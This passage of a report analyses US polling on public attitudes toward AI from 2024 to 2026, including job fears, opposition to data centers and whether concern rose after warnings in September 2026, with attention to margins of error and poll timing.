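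Worry about jobs can also rise by itself, without people thinking AI is more likely to end humanity. Between 2024 and June 2026, the share of Pew's respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, while overall concern rose by 1 point. Quinnipiac found a larger increase, from 56% to 70%, in under a year. Employed people were less worried about themselves, but 30% feared in March 2026 that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025 and 24% in May 2023. In Monmouth's polls, fear for humanity rose but expectations about jobs did not.

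A third survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found a narrow change of opinion. The center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 10 years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | 4.8 |
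| Oppose new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | 4.9 |

Opposition to data centers rose in four months by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, but pessimism about AI itself did not rise. This is some evidence against the idea that anger over data centers has been turning people against AI in general, at least over so short a period.

Interviewing the same people twice makes a change easier to detect because it removes most of the chance variation that comes from drawing different people. When Annenberg looked only at the 1,241 repeat respondents, the margin of error on the first change shrank from 4.8 to 3.7 points, but the change was still too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between these respondents' two answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 0 means the first answer is no guide to the second and 1 means it predicts the second perfectly.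 Most people evidently have a real leaning, but many shift a little from one interview to the next. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, which people have probably thought about less.

### A trend or a reaction to news

A lasting trend in opinion and a reaction to news that fades as attention moves on both produce a higher figure in the second of two polls. Telling them apart takes at least three polls: one before the news, one just after it and one some months later.

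An annual survey is good at measuring slow trends but may miss a short-lived alarm completely. Suppose the warnings of September 2026 raised worry by 8 points and the effect halved every two months. A poll in late September would show nearly all of the increase. By the following June, when Pew might next ask, less than half a point would be left (8 × 0.5^4.5 = 0.35). If the effect took a year to halve instead, Pew would still find almost 5 points.

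YouGov's series suggests that reactions can last a long time. Concern about extinction fell from 46% in April 2023 to 39% in March 2024. If September's alarm fades as slowly, polls taken two or three months later won't show much about whether it is permanent. Rethink Priorities thought in 2025 that worry might be leveling off, but expected it to respond to a major AI event.

### Readings on both sides of September 2026

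Only two of these general series have national figures from before and after the middle of September.

| Series | Last reading before | First reading after |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September 17–20) |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% (June) | – |
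| Annenberg: negative impact over 10 years | 39% (June–July) | – |

Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that the Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the 3-point rise from August is within the margin of error for the difference between the two polls, which is 4.2 points if August's poll had the same 3-point margin that Reuters gives for September's. Even if opinion had never moved, a monthly poll from March to September would have had about a one-in-seven chance of recording its highest figure in September.

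Quinnipiac's figure fell by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Its polls were six months apart, so they could have missed a fall over the summer followed by a rebound. A question about daily life also measures fear of extinction poorly, since a person may find AI useful for work and still worry about what it will eventually do. The two series make a large, general turn against AI in September unlikely, but they can't rule out a sharp rise in concern about extinction.

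YouGov says in a headline that concerns about AI "are rising quickly", based on its poll with The Economist from September 18 to 21. If Democrats, independents and Republicans are equal in number, the party results suggest that about 42% of all adults called the risks "very serious". That figure comes from one poll, so it doesn't show how fast concern was rising or whether the increase began before the warnings.

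Two polls published in October cover the following weeks, but neither has an earlier figure to compare with. The AP-NORC poll that found 64% thought AI was developing too fast also found that about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). People under 30 were more concerned about the pace than those 60 or older, which fits the shift among young adults in the Pew and Bentley-Gallup surveys.

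In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect, 11% said a positive one, and 50% took neither side. The two negative figures can't be compared directly, because almost everyone took a side in October. If the two samples held the same views, 18 points of September's undecided 50 went to "bad" and 31 to "good", so people without a firm opinion leaned towards AI.

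None of these series has a published national result from October to December 2026, so they don't show whether September's worry lasted. Reuters/Ipsos is best placed to supply one, because it asked its question a month before the warnings and again within days of them. With samples of the same size, its figure would have to move more than 4 points from 39% to show with confidence that opinion had changed again.
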